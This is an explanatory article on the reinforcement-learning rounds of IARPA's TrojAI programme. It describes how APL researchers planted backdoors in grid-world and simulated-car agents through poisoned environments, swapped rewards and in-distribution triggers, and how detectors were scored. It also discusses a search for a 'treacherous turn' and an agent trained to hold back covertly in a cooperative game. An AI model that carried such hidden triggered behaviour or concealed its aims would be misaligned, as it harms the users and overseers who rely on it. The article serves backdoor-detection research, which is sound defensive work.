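# Chace Ashcraft and the reinforcement-learning rounds of IARPA's TrojAI

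## What the reinforcement-learning rounds were and who built them

TrojAI, short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, was a research programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The programme paid research teams to write software that detects whether a neural network has a hidden backdoor, and it tested that software in a series of challenges called rounds. Four of the rounds, dated July 2023 to October 2024, used agents trained by reinforcement learning. A team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) designed those agents' environments and backdoors. Chace Ashcraft is first author on the two papers that describe this work.

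### The problem TrojAI set

IARPA illustrates a trojan with a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker who controls the training could teach it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The classifier would still work correctly on people without the patch, so ordinary testing would not reveal the problem. The hidden behaviour is the trojan, also called a backdoor, and the patch is its trigger. IARPA notes that triggers have to be rare, because a common one would disrupt the system's normal results and make its users suspicious.

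The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a buyer who receives a finished network built by someone else and must decide whether to trust it without seeing the training data or the training process. Many organisations are already in that position, since they take models from vendors or public repositories. The programme therefore mostly excluded methods that search a training set for poisoned examples. It also mostly excluded having a person study the model's inputs and outputs, because IARPA wanted an automatic check.

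The task is hard because a badly trained network also makes consistent mistakes, which can look just like a trojan from outside. Reese and colleagues report that such false alarms troubled the programme throughout, and that tests on models from public repositories had identified no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. The programme made its own trojans for the detector competition.

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020 with image classifiers. Language models and object detectors followed, and an extension in 2022 added more kinds of AI and work on removing trojans as well as finding them. Reinforcement learning was an early interest, but it didn't have its first round until July 2023.

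### Agents, rewards and partial observation

An image classifier makes one prediction per image, while a reinforcement-learning agent takes a series of actions in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated room. At each step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. One run from start to finish is called an episode. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, and in deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. During training, the agent acts in the environment and an algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the network's weights so that better-rewarded actions become more likely.

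Researchers model such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a list of seven items written (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ). S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions open to the agent. P gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and R gives the reward. An agent often sees only part of the state (it can't look through a wall), so the list also includes Ω, the set of observations the environment can produce, and O, the probability of each observation given the state just reached and the action that led there. The last item, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

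Two of the seven, R and Ω, matter most for trojans. Whoever sets R decides what the agent learns to do. A trigger is a pattern in an observation, so it lies either inside or outside Ω, and APL's contribution depends on that distinction.

### From Atari to lava

Soon after TrojAI began, Panagiota Kiourti and three colleagues published TrojDRL, which put trojans into agents that play Atari games. Their trigger was a small grey square of pixels in a corner of the screen image. The game itself never draws that square, so an attacker has to slip it in after the game has produced the picture and before the network receives it, a position known in computer security as the man in the middle. (Three of the four TrojDRL authors later appear in the final report among the teams building detectors.)

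TrojDRL was an early work of its kind, but not the first. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (February 2019), Yang, Iyer and colleagues had already trained an agent on a normal environment and a trojan one, choosing between them at random for each episode. In the trojan environment, a trigger appeared at a random moment, and from then on the attacker's rewards replaced the user's.

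The evaluation team considered building on TrojDRL but found it too similar to what they already had. TrojDRL's grey square on a game screen closely resembled the coloured polygons that TrojAI had been putting on photographs of traffic signs since 2020. Reese and colleagues recount that the team set the new models apart by choosing simpler tasks that did not depend on images, in an environment they could easily customise. Three of the four rounds used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds written in Python, where adding an object or changing a reward takes much less work than altering an Atari game.

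The idea that distinguished the later rounds, the in-distribution trigger, came from a short paper by Ashcraft and Karra (2021), *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*. They defined it as a pattern in observations that belong to Ω, the set of observations the environment can produce unaided. They called anything outside Ω a simple trigger, though their later work says "out-of-distribution". In one demonstration, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and the trigger was a cross or T of lava squares. The trained agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the trigger and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes in which it saw the trigger.

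An attacker can use a trigger that belongs to the ordinary scene by arranging it in the scene. An out-of-distribution trigger can be harder to use. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025), the paper that documents the environments of all four rounds, gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits and has a trojan keyed to a few exact pixels. Nobody can reliably produce those pixels with a pen, so the attacker would have to alter the image between the camera and the network, and few real systems offer that access. The drawback of a trigger that belongs to the ordinary scene is that it may also occur by accident, perhaps while the victim is still testing the model.

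Ashcraft and Karra also expected in-distribution triggers to be harder to detect, because detection methods usually look for anomalies. They called this a hypothesis and did not test it. They also claimed that their training method was new. It treats clean and trojan behaviour as two tasks and trains on both kinds of environment in parallel. This seems the weaker of their two claims to novelty, because Yang and colleagues had already come close with their alternating environments. The distinction between triggers has lasted better. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) traced the concept to the 2021 paper, which had "briefly touched upon" it, and found little further study of it since.

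The evaluation team also tried experiments more ambitious than those that reached the leaderboard. They looked for a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an agent hiding an unwanted aim until nobody can stop it, and used environments whose rewards favoured one. None emerged from ordinary training, although the team could easily plant similar behaviour by poisoning. They also briefly worked on groups of agents.

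### The four rounds

Each round is named for its task and date. The counts below come from the final report by Reese and colleagues.

| Round | The agent's task | Training | Test | Holdout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rl-lavaworld-jul2023 | Cross a grid through a gap in a line of lava | 238 | 238 | 238 | 714 |
| rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 | Cross a grid with lava squares in random places | 222 | 296 | 296 | 814 |
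| rl-colorful-memory-sep2024 | Remember an object and go to its match | 48 | 48 | 48 | 144 |
| rl-safetygymnasium-oct2024 | Drive a simulated robot to a target, avoiding a hazard | 80 | 80 | 80 | 240 |
| All four | | 588 | 662 | 662 | 1,912 |

These 1,912 models are about a tenth of the 19,264 that the programme produced for its rounds. Most are tiny, and together they take up about 61 of the programme's 3,259 gigabytes. Randomized LavaWorld alone accounts for 56 of those.

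Only the first round, LavaWorld, used an out-of-distribution trigger. Although the team wanted to move away from TrojDRL, LavaWorld kept TrojDRL's least realistic feature, an attacker who can alter the signal on its way to the network. Ashcraft and colleagues class the triggers in the other three rounds as in-distribution, with some hesitation about the last.

### How a round was scored

The models in a round fell into three sets. The training set was public, and the competing teams, which TrojAI called performers, used it to develop their detectors. The test and holdout sets stayed on machines at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. The test set gave the official scores, and the holdout set served as a check on the test set. Teams could submit a new detector roughly every twelve hours, and with enough submissions a team could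 tune its detector to the hidden test set by trial and error. Such a detector would have done well on the test models but badly on the holdout models.

Teams never received the test models. Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file holding the program and all the software it needs, and shared the file with NIST. NIST's system ran the container on the test models inside an isolated virtual machine with no network connection, then posted the result on a public leaderboard. This was awkward for researchers, whose code tends to work best when they are there to fix problems. But Reese and colleagues argue that sending out the test models would have encouraged people to find the answers by hand, which wouldn't help a buyer who wants an automatic tool.

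Participants had 238 models of the same kind, each labelled as poisoned or clean, which is more than a real buyer with one suspect model would usually have. The programme knew this and cut down its training sets over time. For Randomized LavaWorld, NIST's Michael Majurski told participants that only one example model would be available at first, and that more would follow when leaderboard scores stopped improving (Majurski, 2023, *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*). The holdout set from at least the first round, LavaWorld, is no longer secret. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* includes a public record for it, first issued in September 2025.

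For each model a detector had to state a probability that the model was poisoned. At first the main score was cross-entropy. If y is 1 for a poisoned model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the stated probability, the penalty for that model is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

and the score is the average over all models, with lower being better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores about 0.69. Giving a clean model a probability of 0.9 costs 2.3, giving it 0.99 costs 4.6, and complete certainty in the wrong answer costs an infinite amount.

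That severity caused problems because early detectors were often on the right side of 0.5 but had poorly calibrated probabilities, so a stated 90% did not come true nine times in ten. Teams put a lot of effort into tuning these probabilities, or clipped them to keep them from getting too close to 0 or 1, but neither approach made the detectors better at finding trojans. The programme eventually made AUC (area under the curve) its main measure. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

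AUC and cross-entropy can disagree badly. If a detector gives every poisoned model 0.51 and every clean model 0.49, its AUC is a perfect 1.0, but its cross-entropy is 0.67, barely better than answering 0.5 every time. AUC is the fairer test of whether a method picks up any trace of a trojan. But it doesn't provide the score at which to reject a model, which a buyer needs. It is also coarse on small sets. With 24 poisoned and 24 clean models, moving one poisoned model from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUC by about 0.04.

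### Who did what

IARPA's *TrojAI*, a fact sheet from November 2024, lists ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International as lead performers. It lists NIST, APL, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratory as responsible for testing and evaluation. Of these, NIST and APL are the relevant ones for the reinforcement-learning rounds.

The environments paper has six APL authors: Ashcraft, Ted Staley, Josh Carney, Cameron Hickert, Kiran Karra and Nathan Drenkow. The public listing of its first version, from May 2025, adds Derek Juba, whom the final report places at NIST. NIST ran the test machines and the leaderboard. Its record for the LavaWorld training set, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023), also describes the data as "generated at NIST", and NIST uses the same words for Randomized LavaWorld. Most likely, APL designed the tasks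 and worked out how to plant the trojans, and NIST then trained the models for at least those two rounds. Juba's name on the listing would fit that, but neither institution says exactly how they divided the work.

Ashcraft's name comes first on both the 2021 paper and the environments paper, and he is one of the twelve people the final report lists for APL, but none of these documents separates his contribution from those of his co-authors.

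## The four environments, their triggers and the altered rewards

### How to poison an environment

An attacker plants a trojan in an image classifier by adding the trigger to some of the training pictures and changing their labels. A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own training data by acting, so the attacker has to tamper with the environment instead. The APL team made a second version of each environment, added the trigger to it, and changed its reward to encourage the unwanted behaviour. An agent that trains in both versions learns both behaviours and uses the trigger to choose between them.

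The clean environment (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ) has a poisoned counterpart (S̄, A, P̄, R̄, Ω̄, Ō, γ), where a bar marks anything the attacker may change. The actions A and the discount γ stay the same. Ashcraft and colleagues found that a changed set of observations was common but that a changed reward "seems to be mandatory". If the goal gives the same reward with or without the trigger, the agent has no incentive to act differently when it sees the trigger. The observations need to change only if the ordinary environment can't produce the trigger. Reese and colleagues note that changing the reward alone is often enough.

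All this assumes that the attacker fully controls the training, which the TrojDRL work on Atari agents called the "strong" threat model. TrojDRL also tried a "weak" one, in which the attacker supplies a poisoned environment but the victim runs the training. The APL team used only the strong version, which fits TrojAI's scenario of a buyer acquiring an AI system that someone else has trained.

### LavaWorld

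LavaWorld is a slightly modified version of Crossing, a task included in MiniGrid. The agent starts in the top-left corner of a grid and has to reach a green square in the bottom-right corner. A row or column of lava divides the grid, with one gap where the agent can cross safely. The positions of the lava and the gap vary randomly between episodes. The agent can only step forward, turn left or turn right. The team removed MiniGrid's other actions and found that training became much faster.

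The agent sees only the 7×7 block of grid squares in front of it. Each square has three numbers, one each for its type (empty, lava, goal and so on), colour and state information. An observation therefore contains 147 whole numbers, normally between 0 and 10.

The only reward comes at the goal:

R = 1 − 0.9 t/T at the goal, and 0 otherwise

Here t is the step at which the agent arrives and T is the maximum length of an episode. With T = 250, the limit the team used in training, an agent that arrives at step 25 earns 1 − 0.9 × 25/250 = 0.91, and one that arrives at step 200 earns 0.28. An agent that walks into lava or runs out of time earns 0.

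The trigger changes every number in the observation at once. An observation o becomes

(a·o + b) mod 256

where "mod 256" means the remainder after division by 256. For some agents the team used an additive trigger, with a = 1 and b a whole number from 20 to 200. For others it used a multiplicative trigger, with b = 0 and a from 10 to 24. If b is 100, for example, a square with the numbers 2, 5 and 0 turns into 102, 105 and 100. LavaWorld never produces such numbers, so the trigger is out-of-distribution. The grid itself stays as it was, with the lava in the same place. The trojan behaviour is to walk into the lava instead of going to the goal, which the team chose because it is a catastrophic failure in this task.

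Ashcraft and colleagues added the remainder step to keep the numbers from growing too large, and they suggest it makes the trigger harder to learn or identify when the values are large. On the ranges they give, the step seems to have no effect, because if the ordinary numbers stop at 10, the largest triggered value is 24 × 10 = 240, which is below 256.

### An error in the printed reward

For the poisoned environment, Ashcraft and colleagues print this reward:

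R̄ = 1 − R if the trigger is present and R is above 0, and R̄ = R otherwise

The formula can't be what they used. R is above 0 only at the goal, so the formula changes only the reward for reaching the goal, from 1 − 0.9 t/T to 0.9 t/T. With t = 25 and T = 250, the triggered agent would get 0.09 for reaching the goal and still nothing for entering lava. The goal reward would also grow with t, so anyone who rebuilt the environment from the formula would be training agents to reach the goal late.

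The authors write that any lava square gives a positive reward in the poisoned environment and the goal gives 0, which is the opposite of their formula. Reese and colleagues repeat the faulty formula but also write that entering lava is rewarded when the trigger is present. The reported results support the verbal description. Poisoned LavaWorld agents averaged rewards of 0.94 to 0.95 in triggered episodes, while the printed formula always gives less than 0.9. Most likely the lava and the goal swap rewards, so an agent entering lava at step 25 receives the 0.91 it would otherwise have received at the goal.

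### Randomized LavaWorld

For Randomized LavaWorld, the team wanted a trigger that could be part of the scene. They replaced the line of lava with ten separate lava squares, placed randomly on an 11×11 grid so that a safe path to the goal remained. Almost any small group of lava squares can then appear by chance, so the team could pick one arrangement as the trigger. The agent's observations keep their usual form, and the essential change is to the reward.

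The trigger in the TrojAI round was a cross of five lava squares, one in the center and one each above, below, left and right of it. Once the agent has seen the cross, the altered reward applies until the end of the episode, even if the cross drops out of view. Only the five squares of the cross earn the agent this reward, whereas in LavaWorld any lava does. Ashcraft and Karra used the same rule in their 2021 lava demonstration.

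The team also tried an arrow of three lava squares, which can point in four directions. Teaching an agent to react to an arrow in only one direction was harder than teaching it to react to a cross, which looks the same from all four sides. MiniGrid draws each observation from the agent's point of view, so an arrow pointing north looks different depending on which way the agent faces, and the agent may need something like a compass to tell the directions apart.

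Since triggers have to be rare, it matters how often these patterns turn up by accident. Ashcraft and colleagues say that they are unlikely to occur at random, and a rough count bears this out for the cross. If ten lava squares fall at random on 121 squares, the chance that five particular squares all hold lava is

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (121 × 120 × 119 × 118 × 117)

or about 1.3 in a million. The cross fits on the grid in 81 positions, so it appears in about one layout in 10,000 (nearer one in 2,000 if the outer ring of squares is wall). The arrow does much worse. It needs only three squares, and the same reasoning gives an arrow in some direction in roughly one layout in ten. An agent that reacts to all four directions could easily give itself away during testing.

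A rare trigger makes training harder, though, because the agent has to see it often enough to learn from it. The team therefore placed the cross in or near the agent's view in poisoned episodes. If the cross's position is fully random, the agent can sometimes reach the goal without ever seeing it, and going to the goal is then the correct behaviour even though the environment is poisoned. The team had to record whether the agent saw the trigger in each episode and score the episode accordingly.

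### Colorful Memory

In both lava tasks the agent can choose its next move from what it sees at that moment. The team built Colorful Memory because it wanted a task where that isn't enough, and it thought agents with a memory might be harder for detectors to analyse. NIST's author list for the round's training data includes Ashcraft, four APL colleagues and three NIST staff.

The agent starts in a small room that contains a green key or a green ball. It then goes down a narrow corridor that ends in a T, with a key at one end of the crossbar and a ball at the other. By then it can no longer see the object in the room, and it earns a reward only if it goes to the matching one. An agent without memory would have to guess at the junction, so the team used recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next.

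This is a weak test of memory, since the agent has to update its memory only once. The researchers who made Memory Gym, a later set of memory tasks, pointed this out, and Reese and colleagues agree but consider the task good enough for their purposes. The trigger is out of sight by the time the agent approaches either object, so a poisoned agent must remember both the object and whether it saw the trigger.

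In Colorful Memory, the trigger is a pattern of wall colours. MiniGrid's walls are normally grey, but here each wall square takes one of six colours at random in every episode. The team's main trigger, the End Trigger, is a particular colouring of the seven squares in the far wall and the last two in the corridor. These nine squares allow 6⁹ = 10,077,696 patterns. The Room Trigger uses three wall squares to the agent's left at the start, which allow 6³ = 216. The two triggers can also be combined so that both must appear, which allows 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, patterns.

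A given Room Trigger appears by chance in one episode in 216, so a buyer who ran 300 test episodes would have about a 75% chance of setting it off at least once. By contrast, a buyer who ran a thousand episodes a day would wait 27 years on average for a given End Trigger to appear.

When the agent sees its trigger, it goes to the wrong object. The team reused the LavaWorld reward, which Reese and colleagues give as 1 − R for the rest of the episode. Here too, the printed formula makes little sense if taken literally, because it would give the agent a reward of 1 for every step that normally earns 0. The sensible interpretation is that the two objects swap rewards.

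Poisoned agents also tended to misbehave when the trigger wasn't there, especially when the random wall colours resembled it. To fix this, the team added a third kind of environment, called close-to-trigger, which changed the colour of a few squares in the trigger pattern and rewarded the agent for behaving normally. This taught the agent to react to the exact pattern and reduced false activations.

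### Modified Safety Gymnasium

The last environment is a three-dimensional simulation built on Safety Gymnasium, a set of robot-control tasks. The agent is a small car with two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, so it can go forwards or backwards or spin on the spot. It has to reach a green target and avoid a red hazard. Teal blocks move around the scene but don't obstruct the car.

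A simulated lidar gives the car the direction and distance of objects all around it, with separate channels for the target, the hazard and the wandering blocks. The lidar readings and wheel commands vary continuously, whereas the grid worlds use whole-number observations and three moves.

Reaching the target ends the episode with a large reward, and hitting the hazard ends it with a large penalty. On the way, the car gets a small reward at each step:

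R = (d_goal − d′_goal) − ½ α (d_hazard − d′_hazard), with α = 1 − min(d_hazard, 1)

Each d is a current distance, and each d′ is what that distance will be one step later at the car's present velocity. The first bracket rewards the car for approaching the target. The second penalizes it for approaching the hazard, but only within a distance of 1, and more heavily the closer it gets. Suppose the hazard is 0.4 away, so α is 0.6. A step that brings the car 0.02 closer to the target and 0.01 closer to the hazard gets a reward of 0.02 − ½ × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.017.

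The poisoned reward uses the same formula but swaps the target with the hazard, and the final reward with the penalty. The car therefore learns to drive into the hazard when the trigger is present. Ashcraft and colleagues compare this to an autonomous vehicle heading for the objects it should avoid, or a robot moving into a person's path.

For the trigger, two teal blocks stop wandering and travel with the car, each at a distance of 0.5 and a fixed angle relative to the car's heading, so they might flank it or follow behind. The team drew the first block's angle at random for each trigger and placed the second block 30 to 330 degrees around from the first. In the authors' own experiments, half of the agents trained with only these two blocks and the other half with four. The team expected the extra two blocks to make the trojan harder to plant because they add signals unrelated to the trigger.

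### Where "in-distribution" stops

Ashcraft and colleagues are not certain that the car's trigger is in-distribution. Two wandering blocks could be in the right positions at any one moment, but they would almost certainly not keep those positions while the car drove around. A single observation may therefore be normal even if the sequence is not. They argue that the trigger would still count as in-distribution if random motion had any chance of producing the whole sequence. If the probability is exactly zero, they are unsure and leave the question to future research. They also point out that their car's network has no memory and receives one observation at a time, so the sequence doesn't matter for these agents.

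That last reply works for this experiment. The probability test is less convincing, because in a continuous space any exact arrangement has probability zero, even for a single moment. The test needs some tolerance around the trigger, and the answer will depend on how much tolerance is allowed.

The term "in-distribution" is similarly ambiguous in the grid worlds. Ashcraft and Karra required only that the environment be able to produce the trigger. The later paper describes in-distribution triggers as signals that one would expect to occur in training, testing and use. The End Trigger in Colorful Memory clearly meets the first definition but not the second, because its particular pattern turns up only once in ten million episodes.

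The security argument doesn't really depend on either definition, since an attacker could paint a wall or drive two vehicles alongside a third without any access to the victim's system. Even a physical trigger can fail, since changes in lighting, viewing angle or camera can keep a network from recognising a sticker on a traffic sign. An attacker might not need to activate a trigger that occurs naturally, if an occasional failure at an unpredictable time is enough. Ashcraft and colleagues accept that the concept lacks rigorous analysis, and that it will take more experiments to establish when these triggers are the greater risk.

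The car is an awkward case for the idea that in-distribution triggers are harder to detect. The two blocks produce nearly constant values in the same few lidar positions at every step. The paper compares this to an attacker writing those values directly into the reading, which is how an out-of-distribution trigger works.

### Experiments that did not become rounds

In all four rounds someone planted the bad behaviour on purpose. In its search for a treacherous turn, the team tested whether such behaviour would arise without anyone planting it, using environments in which a signal or a second agent served as the observer. No turn appeared, but this is limited evidence because the environments were so simple. Reese and colleagues add that someone could also plant similar behaviour without poisoning, by training an agent to imitate examples of it.

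The work on groups of agents was brief because the programme had other obligations. It interested the team because several agents might conceal a trojan together, or divide the harmful behaviour so that no single agent looked suspicious. Ashcraft and Karra had published the main positive result in 2021, using Pursuit, a game in which agents cooperate to surround a randomly moving evader. They first trained normal pursuers with no reward for merely touching the evader, so the agents had to learn to surround it. They then retrained one pursuer, giving it the full surround reward for being one step short of surrounding the evader, a negative reward for completing the move, and nothing otherwise. After about 1.2 million frames of retraining, this agent often got into position to finish the capture and then held back.

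## How the agents were trained and selected, and how this differed from the image and text rounds

### Training in LavaWorld

The APL team trained its agents for the three grid-world tasks with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. After the agent has acted for a while, PPO makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, but limits how far a single update can change the policy. The network has an actor, which chooses the move, and a critic, which predicts the reward still to come. PPO compares results with that prediction to determine which actions did better than expected.

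The agent trains in ten copies of the environment at once, eight clean and two poisoned. In LavaWorld it takes 128 steps in each copy, and PPO then updates the network using all 1,280 steps, so each update mixes a lot of ordinary experience with a little triggered experience. Ashcraft and colleagues took this method from Ashcraft and Karra and found that the 8:2 ratio worked well. Other ratios worked too, but Reese and colleagues report that each trojan tended to have a "sweet spot", which depended on the environment, the trigger, the desired behaviour and the training method.

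The team used two small networks. One is convolutional, meaning it slides small filters across the agent's 7×7 view. The other is fully connected and takes the 147 numbers of the observation as a flat list. Going by the published layer sizes, it has about 28,000 weights.

Every 100,000 steps, the team paused training and ran 100 test episodes. Training stopped early if a clean agent reached the goal in more than 98% of them. A poisoned agent had to do the same and also enter lava in more than 95% of triggered episodes. If an agent never passed, its training stopped at 5 million steps. Agents slightly below the 98% threshold can pass under this rule, because each gets up to fifty attempts at a noisy test. An agent with a true success rate of 97% has about a one-in-five chance of passing each time.

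### Changes for the harder tasks

In Randomized LavaWorld, each agent began training on an easier 7×7 grid with five lava squares and no poisoned environments. Once its average reward reached 0.8, the team moved it to the full 11×11 grid with ten lava squares and introduced the two poisoned environments. Ashcraft and colleagues think agents would probably have learned the task without the first stage, but it made training easier and more efficient. They allowed up to 50 million training steps, ten times the LavaWorld limit.

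The recurrent networks for Colorful Memory used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which learn what to keep from earlier steps and what to overwrite. They were difficult to train. They needed hundreds of millions of steps, even though each episode is short, and learned only when the team set their starting weights in a particular way. The team also tried a stopping rule it called patience, which used the average reward over 5 to 20 consecutive updates so that one lucky update couldn't end training. Averaging over more updates didn't clearly produce better agents.

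The eight clean environments were also different here, with four ordinary ones and four of the close-to-trigger kind. Ashcraft and colleagues don't give a rate of false activations before and after this change.

For the car, the team switched to OPAC², an off-policy actor-critic algorithm developed in-house. Unlike PPO, which discards each batch of experience after one round of updates, OPAC² stored up to a million steps and learned from them repeatedly. It trains three networks: a policy, an estimate of the long-term reward from the current situation, and an estimate of the long-term reward from taking a particular action there. The team tried networks with two or three hidden layers, each 181 or 256 units wide. Layers of 181 units have about half as many weights between them as layers of 256 (32,761 against 65,536). Neither depth nor width made a visible difference to success rates.

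### How well the reported agents performed

The table gives average success rates for the agents that Ashcraft and colleagues analysed in detail. In triggered episodes, success means that the agent carried out the trojan behaviour. The ranges cover the different networks.

| Environment | Clean agents, ordinary episodes | Clean agents, triggered episodes | Poisoned agents, ordinary episodes | Poisoned agents, triggered episodes |
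|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 98% | not given | 98–99% | 98% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 100% | 23–25% | 100% | 93% |
| Colorful Memory | 100% | 2–5% | 100% | 100% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 99% | 3–4% | 98% | 98% |

The team selected most of the agents in the table by performance. The LavaWorld agents come from a group that learned the correct behaviour. In Randomized LavaWorld, clean agents had to succeed in at least 90% of ordinary episodes, and poisoned agents in at least 90% of both ordinary and triggered episodes. Colorful Memory applied the same tests with a threshold of 100%, so its perfect scores are not evidence of how easy the trojan is to plant. Only the car's results are unfiltered. The team trained ten agents for each combination of network size and clean or poisoned training, and reported all 80.

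In ordinary episodes, the poisoned Colorful Memory agents earned an average reward of 0.97 and the clean ones 0.91 to 0.93. Success rates don't show this difference because both groups always chose the right object, so the poisoned agents must have reached it faster. They may have trained for longer, since they had more to learn before they could stop. If so, a detector could partly separate the two groups by how thoroughly they were trained, without finding any trojan.

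### Why clean agents passed a quarter of the triggered tests

Clean Randomized LavaWorld agents scored 23 to 25% on the triggered test even though they have no trojan, probably because the scoring rule counts reaching the goal as a success if the agent never saw the cross. A clean agent nearly always reaches the goal, so it would pass nearly every such episode.

The other environments fit this explanation. Clean agents scored 5% or less both in Colorful Memory, where the agent always sees the trigger, and in the car environment, where the two blocks are always present around the car. The alternative is that clean agents walked into the cross in about a quarter of episodes, which is hard to believe when they otherwise avoided lava every time. However, Ashcraft and colleagues also write that they placed the cross so that the agent was guaranteed to see it, which conflicts with this explanation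 unless it applied only to training, as it may have. They don't explain the 23 to 25%.

If the explanation is right, the poisoned agents' 93% is slightly inflated too. If they also missed the cross in 24% of episodes and succeeded in all of those, their success rate when they saw it would be (93 − 24)/(100 − 24), or about 91%.

### How often training worked

To compare the environments fairly, Ashcraft and colleagues also counted how many training runs reached 95% success in each. These counts include many more settings and triggers than the first table.

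| Environment | Clean agents, clean task | Poisoned agents, triggered task | Poisoned agents, clean task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 415 of 450 (92.2%) | 242 of 450 (53.8%) | 419 of 450 (93.1%) |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 496 of 496 (100%) | 99 of 741 (13.4%) | 622 of 741 (83.9%) |
| Colorful Memory | 90 of 180 (50.0%) | 242 of 360 (67.2%) | 310 of 360 (86.1%) |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 240 of 240 (100%) | 239 of 240 (99.6%) | 240 of 240 (100%) |

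Randomized LavaWorld looks far worse here than in the first table. Its selected agents respond to the trigger 93% of the time, close to the car's 98%. But only about one in seven of its poisoned runs reached 95%, while the car fell short of that once in 240 runs. An attacker needs only one working agent, though, and at this rate would get one that responds reliably to the trigger after seven or eight runs on average. That agent would also have to do its ordinary job well, and the table counts the two tests separately, so it doesn't give the share of runs that passed both.

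Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that planting a trojan did not generally harm ordinary behaviour. That seems right for three environments but seems to understate the harm in Randomized LavaWorld, where every clean run learned the task but about one in six poisoned runs did not. In Colorful Memory, poisoned agents learned the ordinary task more often than clean ones. Ashcraft and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest the extra training needed for the trojan may have helped.

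They also conclude that in-distribution triggers can be harder for an agent to learn. The Randomized LavaWorld results support this, but LavaWorld, the only task with an out-of-distribution trigger, had a lower success rate than Colorful Memory or the car task. The tasks also used different networks and training lengths, and the car task used a different algorithm. A fair test would use both kinds of trigger in the same task with the same training budget.

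### From training runs to rounds

The agents in the first table were probably among those that performers received. Ashcraft and colleagues analysed 238 agents in LavaWorld, 48 in Colorful Memory and 80 in Safety Gymnasium, and each number equals the size of that round's public training set.

The programme also kept the models it didn't use. NIST says these were either surplus or missed the release criteria, for example on accuracy or on how reliably the trojan worked, and warns that they "should not be considered high quality". Reese and colleagues count 396 leftovers for Colorful Memory and 240 for Safety Gymnasium. Adding the 144 and 240 models in those rounds gives 540 and 480, which match the numbers of runs in the convergence table, so the table seems to cover everything the team trained for these two rounds. Almost all the car agents met the threshold, so most of their leftovers must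 have been surplus.

The numbers for Randomized LavaWorld are less consistent. About half of all TrojAI models carry trojans. If that holds for this round, about 400 of its 814 models are poisoned, but only 99 poisoned runs in the convergence table reached 95%. Either the round accepted less reliable trojans, or many of its agents came from other training runs, perhaps at NIST. The answer affects how to interpret the detection scores, because a trojan that seldom works may leave less for a detector to find.

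Models in other rounds were also selected. Across the programme, Reese and colleagues count 28,235 leftover models, more than the 19,264 used in the rounds, and 15,464 of the leftovers come from a single text round. The evaluation team wanted accurate models because detectors kept flagging ordinary errors as trojans.

### Fixed examples and generated experience

For the early image rounds, the evaluation team pasted traffic signs onto street photographs, so it knew exactly how many pictures contained the trigger. With agents, it could choose the number of poisoned environments, but each agent's movements determined what it saw. An agent that walks into ordinary lava before reaching the trigger cross learns nothing about the cross. An image classifier also receives the correct label for every picture during training, while a grid-world agent gets at most one reward at the end of an episode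 and has to learn which moves earned it.

The simplest image trojan makes a classifier mistake one class for another, and some TrojAI classifiers had up to four such triggers. In object detection, where a model draws a labelled box around each object, a trojan could delete a box, add one, move one or change its label. An agent's trojan has to control a series of moves. In all four agent rounds, it did this by redirecting a skill the agent needed for its normal task towards the lava, the wrong object or the hazard. This may partly explain why the car learned its trojan so easily, since driving to the red circle takes much the same skill as driving to the green one.

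The triggers also differed. Image triggers were either polygons, later given textures, or colour filters that changed the whole picture. Text triggers were words or short phrases. Most of the agents' triggers were arrangements of things already in the scene, but LavaWorld's was closer to a colour filter because it used arithmetic to change every number in the observation.

The reinforcement-learning rounds shared some problems with the image and text rounds. The image team also put triggers on the wrong class of object and kept the correct label, so that the model would learn the intended rule instead of reacting to every polygon. The close-to-trigger environments served the same purpose in Colorful Memory. The text team also faced the trade-off with in-distribution triggers, because a common phrase attracts little attention but an innocent user may type it.

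Language models could reveal their triggers by reciting them, which these agents can't do because they can only step forward or turn. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model trained on it would complete the phrase when given the first word. The team then kept fixed trigger phrases but trained models to change the meaning of their answers, for instance by answering a question correctly and then drifting into an advertisement.

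### Starting weights and model size

The programme trained models from scratch whenever it could, which was easy for the agents because their networks were small. The object-detection rounds were among the first to use publicly available pre-trained models. All the large-language-model rounds used them too, because training from scratch would have cost too much.

Reese and colleagues explain that networks starting from different random weights end up very different from one another, even when they do the same task. Fine-tuned copies of one public model stay close to the original, so a detector can subtract the original weights and examine the difference. Small agents trained from scratch take little compute to inspect, but a detector has no original to compare them with.

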